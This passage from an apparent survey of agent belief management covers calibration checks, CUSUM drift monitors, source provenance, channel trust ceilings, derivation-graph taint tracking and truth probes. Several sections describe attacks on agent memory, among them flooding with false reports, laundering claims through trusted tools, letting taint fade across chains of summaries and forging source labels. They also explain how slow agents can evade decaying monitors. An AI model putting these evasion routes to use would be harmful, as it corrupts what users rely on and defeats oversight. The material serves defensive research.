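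OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the rule about opposites at least as badly as the forecaster in the example on 58% of question pairs from prediction sites and 52% of pairs based on news articles. Newer models may do better. Across the forecasters tested, consistency on the rule in the backup-script example correlated with accuracy at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. Consistency on the rule about opposites was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the stronger correlations arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

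Paleka and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the adjustment enforced, but not reliably more accurate. They point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

A confident false belief can also pass these checks. Suppose the shop has moved to MySQL, but the assistant remains 95% confident in every session that it uses PostgreSQL. Its confidence never changes, so the belief adds no predictable movement for the martingale test to find. The assistant gives 5% to the claim that the shop doesn't use PostgreSQL, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. It is 90% confident that the backup script works if the shop uses PostgreSQL, and 85.5% confident that the shop uses PostgreSQL and the script works, which is consistent because 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. None of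 these checks reveals the error because they compare the assistant's beliefs only with one another and don't inspect the database server.

### Checks with late answers

Sometimes the system learns later whether a belief was correct, when a test runs, a server replies or a developer confirms a detail. It can then compare the agent's confidence with these outcomes and watch for calibration drift, a growing gap between confidence and accuracy as the agent runs. It is hard to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck without waiting for hundreds of results.

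The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose the assistant holds a series of claims at 90%, and its designers want an alarm if its accuracy has dropped to 70%. After each checked claim, the system adds a number to a running total. The number is the logarithm of how many times likelier that result is at 70% accuracy than at 90%:

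- for a correct claim, ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25
- for a wrong claim, ln(0.3/0.1) = +1.10

The total never drops below zero, so a long good record can't accumulate and hide a later decline. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.

If the first ten results are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, the total goes 0, 0, 1.10, 0.85, 1.95, 3.04, 2.79, 3.89, 3.64, 4.74, and the alarm sounds at the tenth. Four wrong claims in a row would also trigger it. At 70% accuracy, the total rises by an average of 0.7 × (−0.251) + 0.3 × 1.099 = 0.154 per result, so it reaches the threshold of 4 after about 4/0.154 ≈ 26 checked outcomes. While the assistant is 90% accurate, the total changes by an average of −0.116 per result, and a false alarm occurs about once in 750 checked outcomes. A lower threshold would catch the decline sooner but give more false alarms.

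The detector is tuned to a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%. If accuracy slips only to 85%, the total still tends to fall, and it climbs on average only when accuracy is below about 81%. Designers who care about smaller declines can replace the 70% with a higher figure and accept a longer wait. The same formula works for claims held at other levels of confidence, with the stated confidence in place of 0.9 and the suspected accuracy in place of 0.7.

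The 26 outcomes include only claims that have been checked. If the assistant learns the truth about one claim in ten, it will have made about 260 claims before the alarm. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that labelled runs can be expensive, because each one takes model calls, tool use and human evaluation. The answers that come free are a biased sample. A wrong claim about the database gets noticed when it crashes the code, but a wrong claim about why a customer left may never come up again.

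The calculation also treats mistakes as independent. If the false PostgreSQL note leads to five failed commands in an hour, the detector counts five errors and raises an alarm, even if everything else in the store is sound. Grouping failures by the note they depend on would avoid this, but only if the store records provenance.

### Confidence over a long run

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues against scoring each step of a long task separately, because one wrong step can ruin the result however well the agent judged the others. It compares the outcome of the whole run with a single confidence figure, which can be the agent's confidence at the last step, or its average or lowest confidence across the run.

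The point in a run at which confidence is checked makes a large difference to measured calibration. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks. Halfway through, the models were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed, and the expected calibration error was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the error to 0.34. The agents were overconfident throughout but became less so as they worked, which is the opposite of calibration drift.

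Li and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence reached only 0.60 at the halfway point and 0.85 at the end, and none of the alternatives based on the model's word probabilities did better. Recalibrating the confidence scores, for example by subtracting 30 points from each, would reduce the overconfidence but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the runs.

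The main explanation is that agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, agents explicitly switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and averaged 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. Coding agents switch less because their earlier changes to files constrain what they do next. For three models on command-line tasks, confidence measured halfway through a run predicted success with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. A mid-run confidence check is therefore more useful for coding agents than for research agents.

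In a study by Li and colleagues, low confidence at the end of a research run was a reliable warning of failure. Of the runs that ended with the agent less than 80% confident, 95% had failed. But flagging these runs caught only 46% of all failures, and in the rest the agent ended at least 80% confident. For the same number of steps, restarting the low-confidence runs improved accuracy more than interrupting agents midway.

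An agent's confidence can also shift simply because it has read more. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says or does between an empty context and a long one, whether or not anyone tried to persuade it. A running system could check for such shifts by asking a fresh copy of the model the same question and comparing the answers. A difference would not necessarily be a fault, since the agent is supposed to learn from the files it reads.

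*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tries to separate justified belief changes from unjustified ones. It uses 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, in which a user's opinions on subjects such as health and politics develop over time. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, while sessions without new evidence test whether the model nudges the user towards another view. After each session, the model under test estimates the user's current opinions, so the benchmark measures how well models track someone else's beliefs, not how well they manage their own.

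One score measures how closely the model follows changes supported by evidence, and another measures how well it resists drift without evidence. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. This access improved the first score by an average of 0.09 and the second by only 0.02. Myakala and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between adapting and staying stable.

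Their results support this trade-off less strongly than they suggest. Across all seven models, those that were better at following changes also tended to be better at resisting drift, and the evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from comparing GPT-4o with its closest rivals. The drift score is also flawed, because its published formula gives a perfect score to any session in which the user's opinion stays exactly the same, however far the model's estimate moves. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

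A simpler measure from the same benchmark would work well for an agent's own belief store. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved, minus the share of sessions without new evidence in which it moved. If the assistant revises a belief in 70% of the sessions that bring relevant evidence and in 20% of the others, its index is 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest index, at 0.63. The measure would expose both an agent that revises its beliefs without new evidence and one that never revises them, but it doesn't check whether beliefs moved in the right direction.

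### Monitoring a written belief state

All of these checks are easier if the agent's beliefs are written down in a fixed form. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined why AI research agents failed to work out hidden scientific laws from experiments. In about a quarter of the failures it categorised, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept believing the hypothesis. A check that only tests whether the agent noticed the conflict would miss these failures.

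EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses and labels each experiment as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each one. The model then considers these labels when it divides its confidence among the hypotheses. With EpiCompass, agents failed in this way less often and found more of the hidden laws. The written belief state accounts for only part of the gain, because the system also generates several candidate hypotheses at a time and reviews the whole tree before the agent submits an answer. The hypotheses are programs that EpiCompass can run against past experiments, which gives the labels a firmer basis than a model's opinion, but a note about the shop's database has no built-in test of this kind.

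*Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026) proposes a separate monitor that runs alongside the agent and checks whether the agent's whole frame of interpretation still applies. Designers write the frame down in advance, including the quantities it covers, what the agent should expect to observe, and conditions that a program can test. For the assistant, the frame might be "this is a PostgreSQL project", and one condition might be that the current configuration file names a PostgreSQL driver. If a condition fails, the monitor immediately marks the frame invalid and looks for an approved alternative. If it finds none, it restricts what the agent may do and calls in a person.

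For gradual problems, the monitor combines seven signs of misfit into one score, such as how far a request lies from the frame's usual subjects and how much the agent's answers vary when it repeats them. It feeds this score into a version of CUSUM:

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + score(*t*) − μ₀ − *k*),

where μ₀ is the normal level of the score and *k* is a tolerance. A slightly raised score that persists will eventually trigger an alarm, even if no single reading is high. Wetzk does not let μ₀ adjust continuously, because it would then follow a slow decline and make it look normal.

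The assistant whose confidence in PostgreSQL stays at 95% would probably get a low score here too, since its answers are on topic, coherent and the same every time. The condition about the configuration file would catch the error immediately, but only if someone had written that condition and the monitor reads the file itself. Wetzk requires at least one source of information that the agent neither produces nor passes on. The framework is a proposal with eight testable predictions, none of them tested yet.

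Wetzk's running total advances once per observation, whereas many monitors give old warning signs less weight as time passes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that such a monitor can miss constant failure if the agent acts slowly. One of the paper's test monitors adds 0.15 to a score for each error, lets the score decay with a half-life of 150 seconds, and raises an alarm at 0.7. If every action fails and the agent acts once a second, the score passes 0.7 at the fifth error. If the agent acts only once a minute, the score loses about a quarter of its value between actions and levels off at 0.62, so the alarm never goes off.

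Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs with different gaps between actions, monitoring a simulated level of frustration that rose with setbacks and faded with time. With gaps of up to one second, all 20 runs reached the alarm threshold and the alarm stayed on. With gaps of a minute, only one run reached it, and with longer gaps none did. A CUSUM detector that counted observations gave identical results at every speed. When the alarm fired only as the score crossed the threshold, and rearmed only after a clear fall, there were between zero and three alarms per run, but their timing didn't match when people thought someone should step in.

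In live runs with a small, fast model, the typical gap was 1.5 seconds, which is in the range where the alarm is always on. A correction to the paper limits this finding to that set-up. In a slower production system with shorter sessions, the score never had time to build up.

A belief such as the note about the shop's database still becomes less trustworthy over six months, however many actions the assistant has performed. Nous allows for this by gradually moving an entry's probabilities back towards an even split if nothing confirms it, but Singh's tests never used this feature. Wetzk objects that age alone doesn't make a belief invalid, and would use it only as a reason to check more often. For the PostgreSQL note, the assistant would check the configuration file again.

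## How can an agent keep track of where a belief came from?

The assistant can recheck the PostgreSQL note against the configuration file only if it knows the note came from that file. The simplest way to keep track is to store a source with each entry. Stronger designs also record what kind of evidence the source supplied, limit confidence in an entry according to the channel it came through, and extend low trust in an entry to everything the agent derives from that entry.

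### Source labels

A source label is a field on an entry, such as "developer's message, 3 March" or "web page, unverified". People and programs can use it to look up where the entry came from. But the label affects the agent's beliefs only if the language model takes it into account, which models do unreliably.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, instructed models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy material almost every time. They did much better on a second task that also required judging sources, which suggests that models can often tell a good source from a bad one but still copy whatever text they are given.

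Repetition can also outweigh a source label. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

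A text-only label is also easy to forge, as Kwon's fake "system of record" showed. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposes cryptographic signatures to prevent this. The proposal is an Internet-Draft (a working document for a possible internet standard) that expired in September 2026. An independent authority would audit a data source and certify it for one field, such as pharmacology or court records. The source would then sign each reply together with the query, the time, a one-off random number and the agent's identity, so that nobody could alter the reply or reuse it elsewhere.

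Bondar defines four levels of adoption. At level 0 the system records nothing about sources. At level 1 it records who supplied each reply, at level 2 the sources sign their replies, and at level 3 every outside call must also pass through a checkpoint that keeps a tamper-evident log. The certificates cover only the source of a reply, so the scheme doesn't protect against a correctly signed reply that is inaccurate, or against errors in the agent's own reasoning.

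Signatures can even make a guess look official if the agent can write to the source. Suppose the assistant posts its guess about PostgreSQL on the company's wiki and queries the wiki a week later. It gets the guess back with a valid signature. At level 3, Bondar requires that agents have read-only access to certified sources or that the system has another safeguard, such as giving no credit to anything the same agent wrote.

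### Observed, told, inferred or merely stored

Typed provenance records whether a belief is something the assistant read in a file or a conclusion it drew from the file, which a label with only the file's name does not show. The idea comes from research on source monitoring, the process by which people tell what they perceived from what they imagined or worked out.

In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a memory that separately stores verbatim passages, cues for finding them (such as names and dates), and claims. Only claims can serve as facts, and each one must link to at least one verbatim passage. If the retrieved claims don't answer a question, the model has instructions to report insufficient evidence.

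With GPT-4.1-mini, this memory scored 48.26 on BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 400 questions about long conversations, and the next best system scored 40.68. It also did better on questions about contradictory statements (32.3 against 20.6) and on questions the agent should decline to answer (37.5 against 25.0), though both scores are still low. Part of the gain may come from its search and ranking methods, which also differ from those of its rivals. The benchmark tests whether answers match the conversation, so an agent gets credit for correctly recalling a speaker's statement even if the statement is false.

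*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a finer set of types, or roles. Its rules apply to what an agent may assert about itself, its user and the parties they deal with, but the roles also fit the database note.

| Role | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Observed event | The live server identified itself as PostgreSQL at 10:14 |
| Attributed report | A developer wrote, from a verified account, that the shop uses PostgreSQL |
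| Memory interpretation | The assistant's summary of the developer's message |
| Unverified retrieval | A web page states that the shop has moved to MySQL |
| Model prior | The model guesses PostgreSQL because similar shops use it |
| Hypothesis | The same guess, stored as something to test |

The system records an entry as an observation or a report only after checking its origin. For an observation, it checks the device, the data's route, the content and the time. For a report, it checks who sent the message and how it arrived. A developer's message can establish that the developer made the claim, but it can never count as an observation of the server.

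The central rule is that nothing that depends on unverified material can become an observation or an attributed report. However often the assistant summarises the web page, the summary never counts as something the assistant saw or something a trusted person told it. A model prior can become a hypothesis, and the original entry stays in the store unchanged. The rule protects only the top two roles, observation and attributed report, so the designers decide in their policy whether a summary that mixes a developer's message with a web page may count as an interpretation.

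He and Yu also count two entries as independent only if they share no original sources, which they call roots. The system finds these roots by tracing each entry back through its recorded links, so six summaries of one announcement count as one source. It can't trace links it hasn't recorded. If two websites copied a press release that the agent never read, the system can't detect the copying and treats their pages as separate roots.

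The guarantees rest on four assumptions about the surrounding software:

- A reliable, ordered record identifies which entries the store has accepted.
- Every reference leads to an exact version of an entry, or to a marker showing that it is unavailable.
- The policies are authenticated, and nobody can change them unnoticed.
- Every outgoing message passes through the check.

The system must also find every relevant claim in the agent's free-form text. This step can miss claims that a sentence only implies, as He and Yu acknowledge. For example, "The backup script still uses the old MySQL settings" implies that the shop once used MySQL.

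Even if all this holds, the design does not guarantee truth, because an authenticated, well-supported claim may be false and an unsupported one may be true. He and Yu tested their typed rules on 24 hand-written cases, 19 of them claims that the system should block or qualify. A simple source-tag rule let through 18 of the 19, because the tags did not show expired permissions, shared roots between records or later corrections by the user. The typed rules let through none of the 19 and passed all five legitimate claims. The test involved no language model, and He and Yu wrote both the cases and the rules, so it confirms only that the rules work as designed.

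### A trust ceiling for each channel

Types restrict what an entry can become, but they don't determine how much the agent should change its confidence. In Nous, Singh's experimental memory, each report's reliability score, *r*, controls the size of the update. When *r* was estimated from the wording alone, confident falsehoods such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" received an average score of 0.96, while hedged versions received 0.25.

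Since Singh wrote both the statements and the estimator, the result does not measure how often attackers would fool a real product. But because attackers can choose their wording, trust has to rest on something they don't write, and Singh uses the channel through which the claim arrived:

*r* = min(provenance, content)

Here, provenance is a fixed ceiling for the channel, and content is the reliability estimated from the wording. *r* is the lower of the two, so wording can't raise trust above the ceiling. A confidently worded web page with a content score of 0.96, on a channel with a ceiling of 0.2, gets *r* = 0.2. A developer's message on a channel with a ceiling of 0.9 keeps its content score if that score is below 0.9.

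In a simulation, Singh established a belief with four trusted reports and then added false reports on a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. Singh ran each combination 400 times.

| How the memory decides | Attack success with 1 false report | With 3 | With 10 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
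| Channel ceiling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time again. The Bayesian formula was the same in both versions, so the protection came from the ceiling.

### What the ceiling does to repeated claims

Suppose the value is either PostgreSQL or MySQL, and the assistant starts by treating them as equally likely. Each report multiplies the odds of the value it names by *r*/(1 − *r*). A report of PostgreSQL at *r* = 0.9 multiplies the odds of PostgreSQL by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so four such reports give odds of 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1. An attacker then sends copies of a false report that names MySQL.

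| Reliability of each copy | Factor on the odds of MySQL | Copies needed to overturn 6,561 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | No number is enough |

Singh reports that the defence holds at any volume when the ceiling is 0.5 or lower, and fails when the ceiling is above about 0.55. Judging from the arithmetic, this gap seems to exist only because the test stopped at 50 copies. With 500 copies, a ceiling of 0.505 would already be too high.

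The safe limit also depends on the number of possible values. With three values, the formula splits the remaining probability between the other two, so a report at 0.5 doubles the odds of its value against each of them. The four trusted reports together give odds of 18⁴, or 104,976 to 1, but 17 copies of a report at 0.5 outweigh them. Singh's own example of an entry has three values, one of which is "unknown", so 0.5 isn't a safe setting in general.

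When *r* is below the neutral point of one divided by the number of values, each copy lowers confidence in the claim it repeats. An attacker could exploit this in a way that Singh's flood test did not include. To make the assistant believe the value is MySQL, the attacker could post the true value, PostgreSQL, on the distrusted channel. With two possible values, seven such posts at 0.2 would divide the odds of 6,561 to 1 for PostgreSQL by 4⁷ = 16,384, leaving the assistant only 29% confident in it. An honest developer's hedged message, at 0.25, would also lower confidence in the value it names. Designers can avoid both problems by never letting *r* fall below the neutral point.

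These figures again treat copies as independent reports. If the system instead counted reports by root, as He and Yu propose, the 44 copies at 0.55 would count as one report, and the odds would fall only from 6,561 to 1 to about 5,368 to 1. Designers could then give an honest but imperfect channel a ceiling above 0.5 without the number of copies determining the result, at least when the system has a record of the copying.

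### The cost of the ceiling, and laundering

The ceiling blocks true corrections as well as false ones. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%. It was 88% in scenarios with few conflicting reports and 21% in scenarios with many false reports. Some of this loss may come from the neutral-point problem, because when there are only two possible values, a true correction capped at 0.3 counts as evidence for the error.

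The defence also failed completely when the attacker sent the same false reports through a trusted tool. The tool's output was given the tool's own high ceiling, even though it was based on the attacker's data, and the attack's success rate returned to 100%. Laundering can therefore work even against a system that checks sources. When the simulation gave the tool's output the low ceiling of the original source, the success rate fell back to 0%.

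A small coding assistant that Singh built around one software project reproduced the pattern. A web page falsely reporting a move to MongoDB misled an ordinary memory but not Nous. The same claim misled Nous when it came through a trusted tool, unless the system kept the web page's low ceiling. When a true correction came from a distrusted channel, only the ordinary memory gave the right answer.

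These tests are synthetic, and Singh gave the system the correct ceiling for each channel. In a real deployment, developers would have to choose the ceilings and might choose badly. Singh also simulated the tracking of laundered claims instead of building it, and regards that tracking as the hard part of the defence.

### Derivation graphs and taint tracking

Taint tracking carries a source's low trust forward to everything derived from it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) applies this to agent memory. Every entry has a signature, a trust level and a list of its parents, the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. These links form a derivation graph. The trust levels are 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted material), 2 (derived from untrusted material) and 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust.

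Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. The system ignores links at or below a threshold τ (tau), and the new entry takes the worst level among the remaining parents:

trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), over all parents *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Suppose the assistant writes a summary with the configuration file (level 0) and a web page (level 3) in its context, and the threshold τ is 0.3. The summary gets level 3 if the page's weight is 0.5, but level 0 if the weight is 0.2, because the system then ignores the page. If every link in a chain has a weight above the threshold, the level 3 label reaches the end of the chain, however many sessions the chain spans.

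Ouyang and Hou compared the full system with signatures alone on three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped the first attack, in which the false entry had no recognised signature. They failed against the second, in which the entry arrived by a route that gave it a valid signature, and the third, in which the agent itself summarised an outside document and signed the summary. The derivation graph stopped both of these attacks, but signatures alone could not because they showed only who had written the entry.

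In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's intended action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with the full system. In another, an agent set up to trust instructions in tool output carried out the attack in all six banking tasks with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with the derivation graph. Writing a signed entry takes only about 0.2 milliseconds, apart from any extra model call to estimate the weights.

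Those weights are the weak point. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1. It misses no recorded parent, but it taints entries that merely happened to be written while a web page was in view. A second language model can judge influence more selectively, and then the taint can fade. Ouyang and Hou work through a chain of summaries in which the judge's score starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% per step:

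0.90 → 0.63 → 0.44 → 0.31 → 0.22

With τ at 0.3, the label lasts through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. The fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, and the system treats such entries as trusted by default. A long enough chain of summaries can therefore restore full trust to a web page. The same happens if the software fails to record a parent. A threshold of 0.1 would cover this five-step chain. Designers can also change the default to require a recorded parent for sensitive actions, but in tests this blocked one of four harmless workflows, a user's direct reminder to send an email.

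Marking too much material as tainted also makes an agent useless. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 legitimate actions, such as bank transfers and emails, in which trusted and untrusted material shared the same context. A system that blocked any action with untrusted material in its context completed none of them. Another version checked the source of each detail, so that a payee's name could come from a trusted bill but not from an outside to-do note. This version completed nine of the 13 actions and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values, replacing them with values from trusted sources where it could.

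These rules govern sensitive actions such as sending money or running code. The agent may still use a tainted note to answer a question, so the assistant could tell a developer that the shop has moved to MySQL. The model sees the note's trust label, but models often ignore such labels. A system could protect the belief store itself by combining the graph with the ceiling in Nous, giving each derived claim the lowest ceiling among its influential parents. A note drawn from a file with a ceiling of 0.9 and a page with a ceiling of 0.2 would get 0.2.

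That would be too harsh if the file alone was enough to support the note. He and Yu avoid this by recording each complete set of evidence for a claim separately, so that one bad source doesn't discredit a claim that has enough support without it.

### Should the boundaries lie outside the model?

All of these designs except the plain label move some decisions from the language model to ordinary software with fixed rules. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that this is necessary because a model receives its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved web pages as one stream of text. Whatever marks a passage as trustworthy within that stream is also text, so an attacker can write it too. Some imitation of a trusted passage can therefore fool a model or filter that has learned to recognise such passages by their content.

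Bhattarai and Vu compare this to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Filtering for suspicious words reduced the problem, but sending commands and user input through separate channels solved it. Similarly, they want a trusted program outside the model to tag each piece of text with its origin and check the tags. They argue that more training cannot replace the tags, because even a perfectly well-intentioned model cannot verify where text came from if its input doesn't include that information.

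They show formally that any purely learned separation fails on some input with nonzero probability. This is a serious problem for permissions, where a single failure can leak a password, but less so for beliefs, because an agent that holds a claim at 90% confidence already expects to be wrong sometimes. A belief store could tolerate a filter that rarely fails if attackers can't trigger failures at will or keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

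Fixed rules also cover only part of the process. Software can record with certainty that a page came from the open web, but whether a later summary relied on that page depends on what the text means, so the software must either taint everything in view or ask a model. Finding the claims in a paragraph also requires interpreting the text. If a deterministic rule takes a model's judgement as input, an error in that judgement can still make the rule give the wrong result.

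The main objection to fixed ceilings is that they underrate good sources, as the fall from 100% to 54% in Singh's test illustrates. A specialist's personal blog may be the best available source on a rare database fault, but it arrives through the same channel as spam. A single rating per source also ignores the fact that credibility depends on the claim, a problem examined in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh testimony. For example, the shop's configuration file is an excellent source on which database driver the code loads but a poor one on why customers leave.

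One approach is to let the model judge each source in context, but current models do this poorly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' own ratings of sources correlated only 0.41 with outside ratings of reliability. How far the models changed their beliefs was almost unrelated to the outside ratings (0.089) and moderately related to their own (0.46). So they misjudged the sources and only partly acted on their judgements. Bigger and newer models were better at recognising true claims but no better on the measures of source reliability.

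The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. Schuster and colleagues likewise found that models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. If the model alone determines how much to trust a source, an attacker may be able to raise that trust by buying followers.

Narrower rules are a better answer to the objection. Bondar's certificates apply to one field at a time, and Ouyang and Hou's best results came from deciding which sources could settle which details. For the shop, a rule could allow the current configuration file or the live server to settle which database is in use. A web page such as the blog could prompt a check of one of them but couldn't change the note. Somebody has to write these rules in advance, and they don't help with a claim that no trusted source covers. Bhattarai and Vu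 would allow an explicit, logged decision to lift a restriction in such cases, and they accept that the rules will sometimes block legitimate actions.

### Beliefs without a source

A provenance record can be correct even when the claim is false, and it reveals little about the beliefs a model acquired in training.

The assistant believes that pg_dump is PostgreSQL's backup tool because it was trained on many texts that describe it that way. The belief is true, but the assistant has no file, date or author to record for it. He and Yu would label it a model prior, to distinguish it from what this agent has seen or been told. The same label covers both a fact that appears in thousands of manuals and a name that the model has made up. A single confidence ceiling for all model priors would be too low for the well-documented fact and too high for the made-up name.

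Beliefs from training also affect how an agent reads its sources. Suppose the shop's configuration file gives the database server's address but doesn't name the program that runs on it. The assistant writes "uses PostgreSQL" in its notes because most similar projects in the model's training data used it. The derivation graph correctly lists the configuration file as the parent, with a high weight and a trusted level, even though the word "PostgreSQL" came from the model.

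## What can a model's internal activations reveal about its beliefs?

When the assistant writes "uses PostgreSQL" only because most similar projects do, no file or log records that the word came from its training, but the model's internal workings might hold some trace of this. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of often several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to detect a property, such as whether the model treats a claim as true. Probes require access to the model's internals, so customers who can reach a closed model only through its text interface cannot use them.

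### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for Meta's LLaMA-2 models as follows:

1. Write simple statements from a fixed template, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), so that little except truth varies.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, over the full stop at the end. For the model with 13 billion parameters this was layer 15. Swapping activations around this position between a true and a false statement had changed the model's verdict, which suggested that information about truth was there.
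3. Fit a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones.
4. Test it on statements about other subjects.

The simplest direction is the average of the true statements' activations minus the average of the false ones'. Suppose each statement had only two activations, with the true statements at (3, 2) and (5, 4) and the false ones at (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 1), so the direction is (3, 2) and the midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 2). A new statement at (4, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, −1), so its score is 3 × 1.5 + 2 × (−1) = 2.5, which is positive and puts it on the true side. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts 2.5 to 0.92, but this is not a reliable probability until someone has compared such scores with actual accuracy.

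Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds the direction that best separates the training examples, which may tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature. On the larger models, it classified statements about as well as the difference of averages, but the two methods differed when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to alter the model's activations. They added each direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling them true. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant the model labelled them true as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions learned from statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary scored 0.77 with the difference of averages and 0.13 with logistic regression. This is evidence that the model uses something along the difference-of-averages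 direction when it judges whether a statement is true.

### Finding a direction without labels

A labelled probe needs people who know which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its opposite can't both be true. They answered each question with both "Yes" and "No" and recorded the activations for each version. They then subtracted the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the word. Finally, they fitted a direction that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with the lowest possible average of

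(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises sitting on the fence.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Inconsistency | Indecision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled answers. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

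However, the formula doesn't refer to truth. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 in the first row gives the same total, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling was more accurate. CCS can also find the wrong feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" leaves the next most prominent difference between the versions, which may not be the model's knowledge.

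### New subjects, negations and harder claims

A probe is useful to an agent only if it works on claims unlike its training examples. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and the probes for the two larger models then classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this result by comparing the probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. The probes scored 0.97 and the wording classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, so the probes had picked up more than vocabulary.

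In the same recheck, probes trained only on statements of the form "x is larger than y" scored 0.07 on "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A score of 0.07 means the probe got nearly every statement backwards, perhaps because it had learned to detect a big number followed by a small one. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improves transfer.

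Negation causes a similar problem, and its severity depends on which layer of the model the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar statements almost perfectly, but they confused true with false on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already proposed that failures on negated claims depend more on the model than on the type of probe.

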